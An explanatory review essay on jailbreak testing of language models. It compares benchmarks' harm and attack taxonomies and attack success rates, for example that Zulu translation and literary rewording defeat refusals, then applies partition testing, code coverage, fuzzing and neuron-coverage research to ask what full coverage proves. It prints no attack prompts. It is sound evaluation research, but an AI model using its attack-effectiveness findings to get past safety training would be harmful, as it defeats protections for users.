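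The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why combinations of attack and harm category matter. The most successful attack, LAA, worked in 55% of tests overall. It succeeded every time on questions about political activities and never on questions about terrorist content. Translation into Zulu worked only 21% of the time overall, but 40% of the time on terrorist content, the highest rate of any attack. A suite could include every attack and every category and still miss this weakness if it tried Zulu only on other topics.

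Results also varied within cells. For Llama 3.1, the attack never worked in 86 of the 272 cells, always worked in six, and worked in some tests but not others in the remaining 180. A suite with one random question per cell would have full coverage, but on average it would reveal a failure in only about 71 of the 186 cells where Chu and colleagues found at least one.

Ten questions per cell are better but may not be enough. If one-tenth of the possible prompts in a cell would jailbreak the model, the chance that ten random ones all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that questions in the same category may get different responses and leave that variation to future research.

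A grid also needs a column for plain requests. Across all models, the models gave prohibited answers to questions about political activities 86% of the time with no attack and 70% with one. Chu and colleagues think strongly trained models may react to the jailbreak text itself.

### Who decides what is on the axes

Each suite's researchers chose their own categories. Samvelyan and colleagues expanded the list used by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Chu and colleagues started from company policies but left out child endangerment, so a suite can cover all 16 of their categories without testing for it. Maple and colleagues dropped one of MLCommons's twelve hazards, specialized advice, because the rules allow such advice if the model adds a disclaimer. Xie and colleagues suggest that users of SORRY-Bench ignore any category they consider acceptable, which also changes the number of categories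 against which coverage is measured.

Dropping or merging categories can hide gaps in a test suite's coverage. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) starts from a dataset with 19 categories, one of them harmless. It drops two that have few prompts, espionage and tax evasion, and merges five others into related categories, such as self-harm into hate speech. A suite that covered every original category except those seven would cover 12 of the original 19 (63%) but 100% of the new list.

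Converting one list of harm categories into another does not show which list is right. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) identifies at least ten incompatible ways of labeling harm and describes its own conversion as "a documented judgment, not a measurement." It keeps the original labels so that readers can redo the conversion. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, notes that several leading laboratories use the MLCommons hazards as a reference but that many organizations have their own definitions.

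Lists of attack styles also differ. *SoK* (2026) compares the MLCommons jailbreak categories with a classification based on how attackers construct a prompt. The MLCommons category for encoding and Unicode tricks splits into several groups in the second classification, including ASCII art and invisible characters. Automated prompt optimization has no counterpart there because it is a way of finding prompts, not constructing them. A suite with full coverage under one system may therefore have gaps under the other.

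In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) compared several benchmarks on one grid. They compiled a list of 507 attack types and methods from 932 papers and their own analysis of possible threats, then sorted it by four targets, such as bypassing safety training or disrupting a service, and six techniques. Three major benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%). HarmBench, which tests for harmful answers, shared no cell with the other two, which test whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent.

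That 25% gives every cell equal weight. The six cells the benchmarks reach contain 409 of the 507 entries, or 81%, so most known attacks are in those cells, although the benchmarks do not test all of them. Assigning an attack to a cell also takes some judgment. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it chose the same cell for 80.5% of them.

None of these researchers claims a complete list of possible jailbreaks. Iyer and colleagues designed their grid to fit everything in their collection of papers, but they note that other divisions are possible. Chu and colleagues tested 17 of the more than 200 attacks that they say researchers have published. Xie and colleagues call their taxonomy extensive, and they considered it finished when four people agreed.

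### How current models score on fixed suites

The MLCommons benchmark from October 2026 gives results by hazard and by attack category, but not for each combination of the two. The table shows the share of answers judged unsafe for some hazards, averaged over eight open-weight models.

| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
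| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The attacks narrowed the differences between hazards and affected small models much more than large ones. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points on average. It fell for three of the five larger models: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the prompts, or gave answers that the judge misread.

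The published scores also cover only seven of the suite's eight attack categories. Maple and colleagues excluded the one attack for content framing and deception because the judge could not evaluate it properly.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on harmful requests from MLCommons in 15 harm categories. The requests succeeded 3.84% of the time in their original wording and about 55% of the time when rewritten in five literary and scholarly styles, with rates from 37% to 65% depending on the style. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewritten requests, at 16.7%. A test suite with only the original wording could cover every harm category and still miss most of these failures.

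Developers also run their own fixed suites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of jailbreak prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, which other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and lower ones for its predecessors, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected this gap because the prompts targeted earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's result does not depend only on familiar attacks. The tests left out the additional safeguards that protect the public product.

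Newer models do not always do better on fixed tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded undesirably to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though this result came from Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, not a jailbreak suite.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that change their approach over several turns. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

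## Partition testing and code coverage: what full coverage shows in ordinary software

A jailbreak suite with full coverage has at least one prompt in every cell. Using that prompt to represent the whole cell assumes that the other prompts in the cell would get the same result. Software testers have studied this assumption since the 1970s in work on partition testing, which divides all possible inputs into cells and tests at least one from each. They have also measured how well coverage of ordinary code predicts how many faults the tests find.

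### Homogeneous cells

A cell is homogeneous if every input in it passes or every input in it fails. If the cells include all possible inputs and each cell is homogeneous, one passing test per cell proves the program correct. Goodenough and Gerhart called homogeneity "reliability" in 1975, and Weyuker and Ostrand called homogeneous cells "revealing" in 1980. The word "homogeneous" comes from Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990).

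In the restaurant function, the four paths are homogeneous cells, because the program crashes for every party on one path and for none on the other three. One test per path was therefore certain to expose the bug.

Branch coverage uses larger cells, and they overlap. The cell for a true outcome on line 6 contains every party that asks for a split, with or without guests. Some of these inputs pass and others fail, so a test with three guests covers the cell without a crash. Hamlet and Taylor explain that testers can always divide overlapping cells along their intersections into separate ones, which in this function gives the four paths again.

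Whenever partition testing misses a bug, some narrower cell would have caught it, but testers can usually draw that cell only after they know about the bug. Hamlet and Taylor compare them to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* similarly assumes that a division into homogeneous cells exists, but that nobody knows in advance which cells fail.

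Hamlet and Taylor also describe a partition that is always homogeneous. For a program that reads the three sides of a triangle and prints its type, they group inputs by what the program prints and what it should print. One cell holds the equilateral triangles for which the program prints "equilateral", and another holds the isosceles triangles for which it prints "equilateral". The program is correct exactly when all the mismatched cells are empty. Testing cannot show that they are empty, because failing to find an input in a cell does not prove that there is none. For a jailbreak suite, the mismatched cell contains the prompts that a model should refuse but answers, and running the suite is a search for them.

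The cells of real jailbreak suites are far from homogeneous. In Chu and colleagues' grid, for example, most cells had both successes and failures for Llama 3.1. Narrower cells would reduce the mixture but not remove it. Image classifiers can fail on a picture that differs imperceptibly from one they classify correctly, so even a very fine cell may be mixed. A language model's answers also vary between tries, so a cell with a single prompt may not be homogeneous either.

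### The chance of finding a failure

If full coverage cannot prove a model safe, it might still make a suite more likely to find a failure. The formula for repeated tries of one prompt also works for random inputs. If a share θ of all inputs fails, the chance of at least one failure among n independent random inputs is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

Now suppose a tester divides the inputs into cells, where cell i has failure rate θᵢ, and draws nᵢ random tests from each. All the tests in cell i pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Multiplying over the cells gives the chance that the whole suite passes, so the chance of at least one failure is

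1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where ∏ stands for the product over all cells. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used these two formulas to compare partition testing with random testing.

GPT-4's failure rates on the seven templates in *FuzzLLM* allow the same comparison for jailbreaks. The eight-prompt covering suite has one prompt from each template and a second from the three-class template. The chance that it finds nothing is

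0.945 × 0.936 × 0.960 × 0.617 × 0.867 × 0.909 × 0.823 × 0.823 ≈ 0.28

Suppose that random prompts are equally likely to use each template. Their failure rate is then the average of the seven rates, 13.47%, and the probability that eight prompts reveal no failures is 0.865⁸, or about 31%. Full coverage of templates and constraints lowers this probability by about three percentage points, but adding a ninth random prompt would lower it more.

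Both figures assume that the draws are independent, which is only roughly true of the covering suite because its prompts have to use different constraints. The rates also include the judge's mistakes.

Other choices of eight prompts give quite different results. The table assumes five constraints per class, as before, which makes a pool of 5,160 prompts.

| Eight prompts | Templates covered | Constraints covered | Chance of finding no failure |
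|---|---|---|---|
| One per template, plus a second three-class prompt | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Random, with each template equally likely | varies | varies | 31% |
| Random from the pool of 5,160 | varies | varies | 21% |
| One per template, plus a second that joins role play and output constraint | 100% | 93% | 21% |
| All eight joining role play and output constraint | 14% | up to 67% | 2% |

Random prompts from the whole pool do better than the covering suite because 58% of the pool comes from the three-class template, which has an above-average failure rate. The suite with the lowest template coverage is by far the most likely to find a failure, since all its prompts come from the template on which GPT-4 fails most often. To build that suite, a tester would have to know beforehand which template that was, and the suite would not test the other six.

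### When dividing the inputs helps

Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 or 50 cells and drew one test from each cell. Each cell had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Although most cells were almost homogeneous, partition testing had little advantage over random testing. With 25 cells, 32 random tests were as effective as one test from each cell. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective because it doesn't require working out the cells.

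Hamlet and Taylor doubted this result and tried to overturn it. When they repeated the 25-cell simulation, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. They then varied the number of cells, the number of tests per cell, the share of failing cells and how homogeneous the cells were. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

Hamlet and Taylor then gave the cells with high failure rates a smaller share of the inputs. Random tests seldom land in a small cell, whereas partition testing always takes a test from it. In one version the gap grew to 71% for partition testing against 48% for random testing. They concluded that partition testing's advantage comes from extra tests where failures are likely, and that homogeneity matters much less.

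In their simplest model, partition testing has its largest advantage over random testing when every input in one cell fails. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, each equally likely to receive a random input. One test per cell is certain to find the failure, while 1,000 random tests find it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, because some cells get several tests and others get none. If only one input in 100,000 fails, the two methods are almost equally likely to miss it.

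Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that partition testing does at least as well as random testing when all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests, as Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995) report in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*. This follows from the two formulas. With K equal cells and one test in each, the partition suite finds no failure with probability ∏ (1 − θᵢ). For K random tests, that probability is the average of the factors 1 − θᵢ, raised to the power K. A product of K numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the Kth power of their average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. For GPT-4, one prompt per template finds no failure 34% of the time, against 36% for seven random prompts with each template equally likely.

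Chen and Yu later extended the proof to cells of different sizes, provided the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its size. The eight-prompt covering suite doesn't meet this condition for the pool of 5,160, so random prompts from the pool can beat it. Each single-class template produces 120 prompts, each two-class template 600, and the three-class template 3,000, so the smallest proportional suite has 43 prompts, 25 of them from the three-class template. In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defended the usefulness of partition testing and disputed some of the earlier conclusions.

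For jailbreaks, nobody knows the true size of a cell. The figure of 3,000 prompts depends on how many phrases the suite's author listed and does not measure how often people send such prompts. A tester who wants a proportional suite must first decide which distribution of prompts to represent.

Testers who mainly want to find failures can run extra tests where they expect them. Hamlet and Taylor call this suspicion testing and suggest concentrating on routines that have failed before, that changed late in the design, or that the least experienced programmer wrote. A jailbreak tester could similarly write more prompts for attack classes that worked on earlier models. Hamlet and Taylor warn that such tests lose their value once developers fix the faults the tests exposed. For example, Rainbow Teaming's old prompts almost never worked on Llama 2-chat 7B after training, although a new search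 still found failures.

### What a run without failures shows

If a random sample of tests finds no failures, a tester can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. This bound does not depend on cells. NIST (1998) considered using such confidence levels as an alternative to exhaustively testing whether software conforms to its specification.

Suppose n random prompts all draw acceptable answers. If the true failure rate were θ, this would happen with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for θ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For small θ, (1 − θ)ⁿ is close to e^(−nθ), and e⁻³ is close to 0.05, so

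θ ≤ 3/n, approximately

With 300 passing prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so a program needs about 4.6 million passing tests to show that it fails less than once in a million uses. Hamlet and Taylor contrast this with a typical partition test that tries one input in each of 100 cells. They calculate that even if this suite is as good as a random one, it gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

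The bound applies only to the distribution from which the prompts were sampled. If 300 random role-play prompts from FuzzLLM pass, the result covers FuzzLLM's role-play prompts, with the same model and settings. It does not cover translated prompts or role-play prompts from another list. The bound also does not apply to a covering array, because its prompts are chosen by a rule, not at random. Attackers do not draw from the tester's distribution, and a 1% failure rate in the pool of 5,160 could mean that about 51 prompts fail every time.

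Judge errors also weaken the bound. If the judge catches 83.6% of violating answers, as the MLCommons judge did when compared with human labels, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.6/n.

By the same calculation, a single passing prompt rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95% in its cell. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per cell, and even if all ten pass, the cell's failure rate could be as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% in each of the benchmark's 924 cells would take about 300 random prompts per cell, or 277,200 in all. Showing that the average failure rate across the whole grid is below 1% takes only about 300 prompts in total, but a few cells could still fail every time.

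The same limit applies to repeated tries of one prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in 1,000, a single try will almost certainly miss the problem, while 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one harmful answer. If a million people each send the prompt once, about 1,000 of them will get a harmful answer. A tester would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing every prompt in FuzzLLM's 840-prompt pairwise suite that many times would require about 2.5 million answers.

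When the number of answers a tester can collect is limited, trying new prompts is sometimes better than repeating old ones. Suppose one prompt in ten fails half the time, the others never fail, and the tester can collect 100 answers. With 100 different random prompts, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. With ten random prompts tried ten times each, it is about 35%, because all ten may well be prompts that never fail. New prompts are therefore better for finding out whether the model fails anywhere in the distribution, but measuring how often a particular prompt fails requires repeating it.

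### Code coverage and faults in real programs

These formulas describe idealized cells, so researchers have also measured whether suites with higher code coverage find more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five open-source Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines each, including a compiler, a database and a charting library. From each system's own tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on), for a total of 31,000 suites.

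The researchers measured how many faults each suite could find by making mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a missing call. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. The researchers calculated the share of all mutants that each suite detected, and the share it detected among mutants in code it had executed. The second figure measures how thoroughly a suite checks the code it runs.

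They compared coverage and detection using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of suites that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that both measures put 90% of pairs in the same order. The table gives τ for statement coverage when suites of all sizes are compared together.

| System | Share of all mutants | Share of mutants in executed code |
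|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger suites cover more code and also detect more mutants, so suite size could explain much of the correlation between coverage and mutant detection. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, it dropped to essentially zero. For Apache POI, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants detected fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. Across the five systems, the correlation was generally moderate for the share of all mutants detected and low for the share detected among mutants in executed code.

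Stricter criteria did not help much, because statement coverage, decision coverage (also called branch coverage) and a version that also examines the conditions inside each decision ranked the suites almost identically, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program but not as a target. They acknowledge that their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had seen a stronger relationship. They also treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of a system's mutants.

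Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, object to holding suite size fixed. Developers write each test to exercise something new, rather than picking tests at random or aiming for a set number, so coverage and suite size rise together. Holding either one fixed therefore weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, so a weaker correlation for coverage at a fixed size does not show that size is the real cause.

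They also point out that when the outcome is whether a suite found a particular fault, its correlation with a normally distributed coverage score cannot exceed about 0.8, or 0.58 if 10% or 90% of suites find the fault. For example, 23 of 6,068 available tests reveal one fault in the Closure Compiler, so about 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the tests will find it. Even a perfect relationship would then produce only a moderate correlation. This objection applies mainly to a 2018 study of individual faults by Papadakis and colleagues. Inozemtseva and Holmes correlated coverage with the percentage of mutants detected, which does not have the same limit.

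Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real faults that developers had found and fixed in Java programs. They built each suite by considering tests in random order and keeping only those that covered something new, stopping when no test could raise coverage further. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared each suite with random suites of the same size. The suites guided by coverage were more likely to find the fault at every size, which is evidence that coverage is a useful guide for choosing tests.

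The experiment also bears on using coverage to decide when to stop testing. The researchers took suites that found a fault and cut them down to smaller ones with the same coverage. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to find the fault. When the researchers instead kept enough tests to detect every mutant that the larger suite had detected, most suites still found the fault. Because the suites reduced by coverage had the same coverage scores as the originals, nobody could have seen the loss in fault detection from those scores.

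A measure from Chen and colleagues helps explain why. It is the share of tests covering a given item on the coverage list that also reveal a given fault. A share of 100% means covering the item guarantees finding the fault, as in a homogeneous failing cell. In the restaurant function, the item "line 6 is true" has a share of 50% among the four tests, while the path with no guests and a split has 100%. The equivalent for a jailbreak template is its attack success rate. The highest rate against GPT-4 was 38%, so covering any template once was far from guaranteeing a failure.

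### Coverage and bugs in fuzzing

Fuzzers produce so many tests that the size of a suite matters less than the running time. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times for 23 hours, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers generated 341,595 bug reports, which two engineers, with the help of software, reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

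As a fuzzer reached more branches, it found more bugs. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.91, on a scale where 1 means they always rise together. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the researchers tracked each fuzzer over time, and neither count can fall during a run.

Comparing one fuzzer with another is a harder test of coverage. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs found, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.50. The fuzzer that reached the most code was often not the one that found the most bugs. When two fuzzers had statistically significant differences on both measures, the share of programs on which one was better by coverage and the other by bugs was usually 10% to 20%.

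Coverage was also a poor sign that a fuzzer had finished finding bugs. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers reached most of the branches they would ever reach, but they continued to find bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two-thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

Four years later, Madadi, Lee, Böhme and colleagues (*In Bugs We Trust*, 2026) found that much of the disagreement may come from the bug counts. They randomly split 16 of the benchmarks into two halves, ranked nine of the fuzzers on each half, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. They also ran a similar experiment on Magma, a collection of programs to which its makers had added known bugs. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from the two halves.

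| Rankings compared | 2022 programs | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs and bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage and bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On the 2022 programs, ranking fuzzers by coverage was a better way to predict which would find the most bugs in other programs than ranking them by bugs found. On Magma, the two rankings predicted this about equally well. Bugs are rare and unevenly spread, so a few lucky finds can change a ranking, whereas every run reaches thousands of branches. When each half of the 2022 data had only one program, the bug rankings from the two halves were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

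This makes coverage useful for choosing between fuzzers when bugs are scarce. Jailbreak testers often have plenty of failures to count, so they have less need for a substitute for failure counts. The argument also depends on the fact that a fuzzer cannot trigger a bug in program code it never runs. No comparable experiment shows that a search covering more jailbreak templates finds more failures on other models.

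### How aviation rules use coverage

Aviation is the best-known case of regulators asking for full structural coverage. The standard DO-178C, like its predecessor DO-178B, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software. Under MC/DC, tests must produce both outcomes of every decision and show that each condition in it, such as "on the ground" in "on the ground and brakes applied", can change the outcome by itself. Less critical software needs only decision coverage or statement coverage.

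MC/DC does not guarantee correct code. Both decisions in the restaurant function have a single condition, so for this program MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage. The tests (3, yes) and (0, no) satisfy MC/DC but do not trigger the crash. Inozemtseva and Holmes argue from their results that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

Their experiment, however, used random selections of existing tests, and the aviation standard, DO-178C, uses coverage differently. Engineers first write tests from the software's requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests execute. Unexecuted code may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing or incomplete, or that the code serves no purpose. The engineers have to find out which and correct it. Coverage is thus a check on the tests and requirements, and it supplements reviews and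 other evidence that the software is right.

Suppose the restaurant's developers begin with the tests (3, yes) and (3, no), because their requirements mention only parties with guests. Branch coverage is 75%, and the tests miss only the false outcome on line 3. If the developers only wanted a higher score, they could add (0, no), reach 100% and leave the bug in place. If they instead ask why no test reached that outcome, they will notice that the requirements never mention a host who dines alone. They would then add a requirement that this host pays the full amount whether or not anyone asks for a split. Testing both cases exposes the crash.

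## Neuron coverage: the proposal and the studies that tested it

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the Python code that runs the network is short and almost any input executes all of it. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave ten random inputs to each of 15 networks, and every set of ten executed 100% of the lines. A network's behavior depends mainly on numbers learned from data, so they proposed neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines of code. Most studies of the measure used image classifiers, though researchers have since applied it to language models.

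### Neurons, activations and adversarial examples

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixels and the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "cat" or "car". The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

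A network that classifies ordinary images well can still fail on an adversarial example, which is an image that someone has changed very slightly to cause an error. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. The studies below often use two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps every pixel close to its original value. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

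These studies count an altered image as a failure if the network no longer gives it the original image's label. This makes failures easier to judge than in jailbreak testing, as long as the change is small enough that the original label is still right.

### The formula and its threshold

Pei and colleagues call a neuron activated if its activation exceeds a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input in the suite activates:

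NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the test suite, N is the set of all neurons, and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. The formula in the 2017 paper has "for all x", but in the paper's text and experiments, a neuron counts as covered as soon as one input activates it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected formula.

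Activations in different layers can differ greatly in size, so researchers usually rescale each layer to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. Suppose a layer has six neurons with these rescaled activations on two images:

| Neuron | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, image A activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Image B adds neuron 4 and raises coverage to 83%. With a threshold of 0.75, only neuron 1 counts as activated, and coverage is 17% with or without image B.

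Neuron coverage cannot exceed 100%, never falls when a tester adds an input, and does not depend on the order of the inputs. Kim and colleagues found that a later measure, NLC, can fall when an input is added and can change with the order of the inputs.

Measured coverage can depend more on the threshold than on the tests. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran the standard test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, through networks of different depths. In a 54-layer network, the same images covered 99.95% of neurons at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9. A 21-layer network of the same family had almost the same coverage at 0.3 but 43.14% at 0.9. The study measured only coverage, so it does not show which threshold, if any, is best for finding failures.

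### The case for counting neurons

Pei and colleagues compared a neuron to a program statement because both take results from earlier steps and pass new results on. A neuron influences later neurons less as its activation falls, and not at all at zero. They also argued that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so activating more neurons should exercise more of the rules the network has learned.

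Two measurements supported this view. The ten random inputs that executed all the code activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, so neuron coverage could still differ between test suites. In a classifier of handwritten digits with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Pairs of images shared an average of 74 activated neurons when they showed the same digit and 46 when they showed different digits.

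Their main example, a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, is less convincing. The network has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". It might mistake a clown's face for a car, and random tests would probably miss this because they rarely include a red nose. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. A red car and an ordinary face activate both neurons, so a suite can have full coverage without including a clown's face. Constraint coverage of jailbreak templates misses combinations in the same way.

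The researchers also built DeepXplore, a tool that uses neuron coverage to guide testing. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It then changes the image along a gradient both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new image.

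DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements, but its search for disagreement could have produced them without the coverage goal. Pei and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by running the tool with and without that goal, from 2,000 starting images each time.

| Run | Disagreements without coverage goal | With coverage goal | Neuron coverage without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
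| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The researchers considered this acceptable because many disagreements have the same cause, and they reported that it made the images more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average difference between each new image and its starting image. The increase therefore shows that the search made larger changes, but the new images may not reveal more kinds of failure.

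DeepXplore also showed that a test set can activate every neuron and still miss inputs that reveal disagreements. For three networks that detect malicious PDF files, the ordinary test set of 10,000 files already activated every neuron. Starting from 2,000 of those files, DeepXplore still found between 789 and 1,253 altered files per network that revealed disagreements. Full coverage was harder to reach for image networks. When the researchers timed how long DeepXplore took to reach it, they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. This made 100% easier to reach, as removing the difficult items from a list of templates would.

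### DeepGauge's finer criteria

Neuron coverage treats activations of 0.76 and 1.0 alike if the threshold is 0.75. In 2018 another group published DeepGauge, a set of criteria that make finer distinctions. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines these criteria compactly. Three of them use the lowest and highest activations each neuron reached on the training data.

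- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. It is the share of all sections, across all neurons, that some test reaches.
- Boundary coverage counts two regions per neuron, one below its training range and one above it. It is the share of these regions that some test reaches.
- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the range.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

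For example, suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 during training and k is 5, so each section is 2 wide. Three tests that produce activations of 1, 5 and 12 reach two of the five sections, so this neuron's multisection coverage is 40%. The value 12 falls in the upper region, so boundary coverage is 50% and strong activation coverage is 100%.

Some of these criteria subsume others by definition. Full boundary coverage implies full strong activation coverage, and full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 implies full neuron coverage at 0.5. Yan and colleagues found that many of the criteria rise together, but could not establish a general ranking like the one for code coverage, which runs from statement coverage to path coverage.

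Dividing each neuron's output range into more sections lowers the coverage score for the same set of tests. In the 54-layer network that Li, Mao and colleagues measured, k-multisection coverage fell from 99% with 10 sections per neuron to 58% with 10,000.

DeepGauge also includes a raw count of top-k patterns, where a pattern is the full list of the k most active neurons in every layer. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, this count measured little more than the size of the suite, because it rose almost in proportion to the number of images, at nearly the same rate for ordinary images as for adversarial ones.

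Researchers have continued to propose criteria that count neurons. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists several from 2022 to 2024, including some that count only the neurons the criteria's designers consider critical.

### Adversarial examples inside covered cells

If a suite with full k-multisection coverage passes, every section of every neuron's range contains a passing test. This would be strong evidence only if inputs in the same section either all passed or all failed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that they do not. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, but the available natural images were very sparse. A tester who covers a section with a natural image therefore learns little about the adversarial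 examples in the same section.

Yan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They modified a gradient-based attack to limit how much its images changed coverage, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight of their models. An attacker can therefore find many failures while activating few neurons that earlier tests missed. For this kind of failure, full coverage does not indicate that testing is complete.

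Li, Ma and colleagues also argue that earlier testing tools probably succeeded because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. This fits DeepXplore's own comparison, in which the tool found more disagreements without the coverage goal.

### Comparing coverage across 100 models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage is related to robustness, a network's ability to withstand small changes to its inputs. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which produced 100 models including the originals. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

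One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image has to change before the network's answer can change. Its rank correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so models with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. A second measure, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. It had no significant correlation with neuron coverage.

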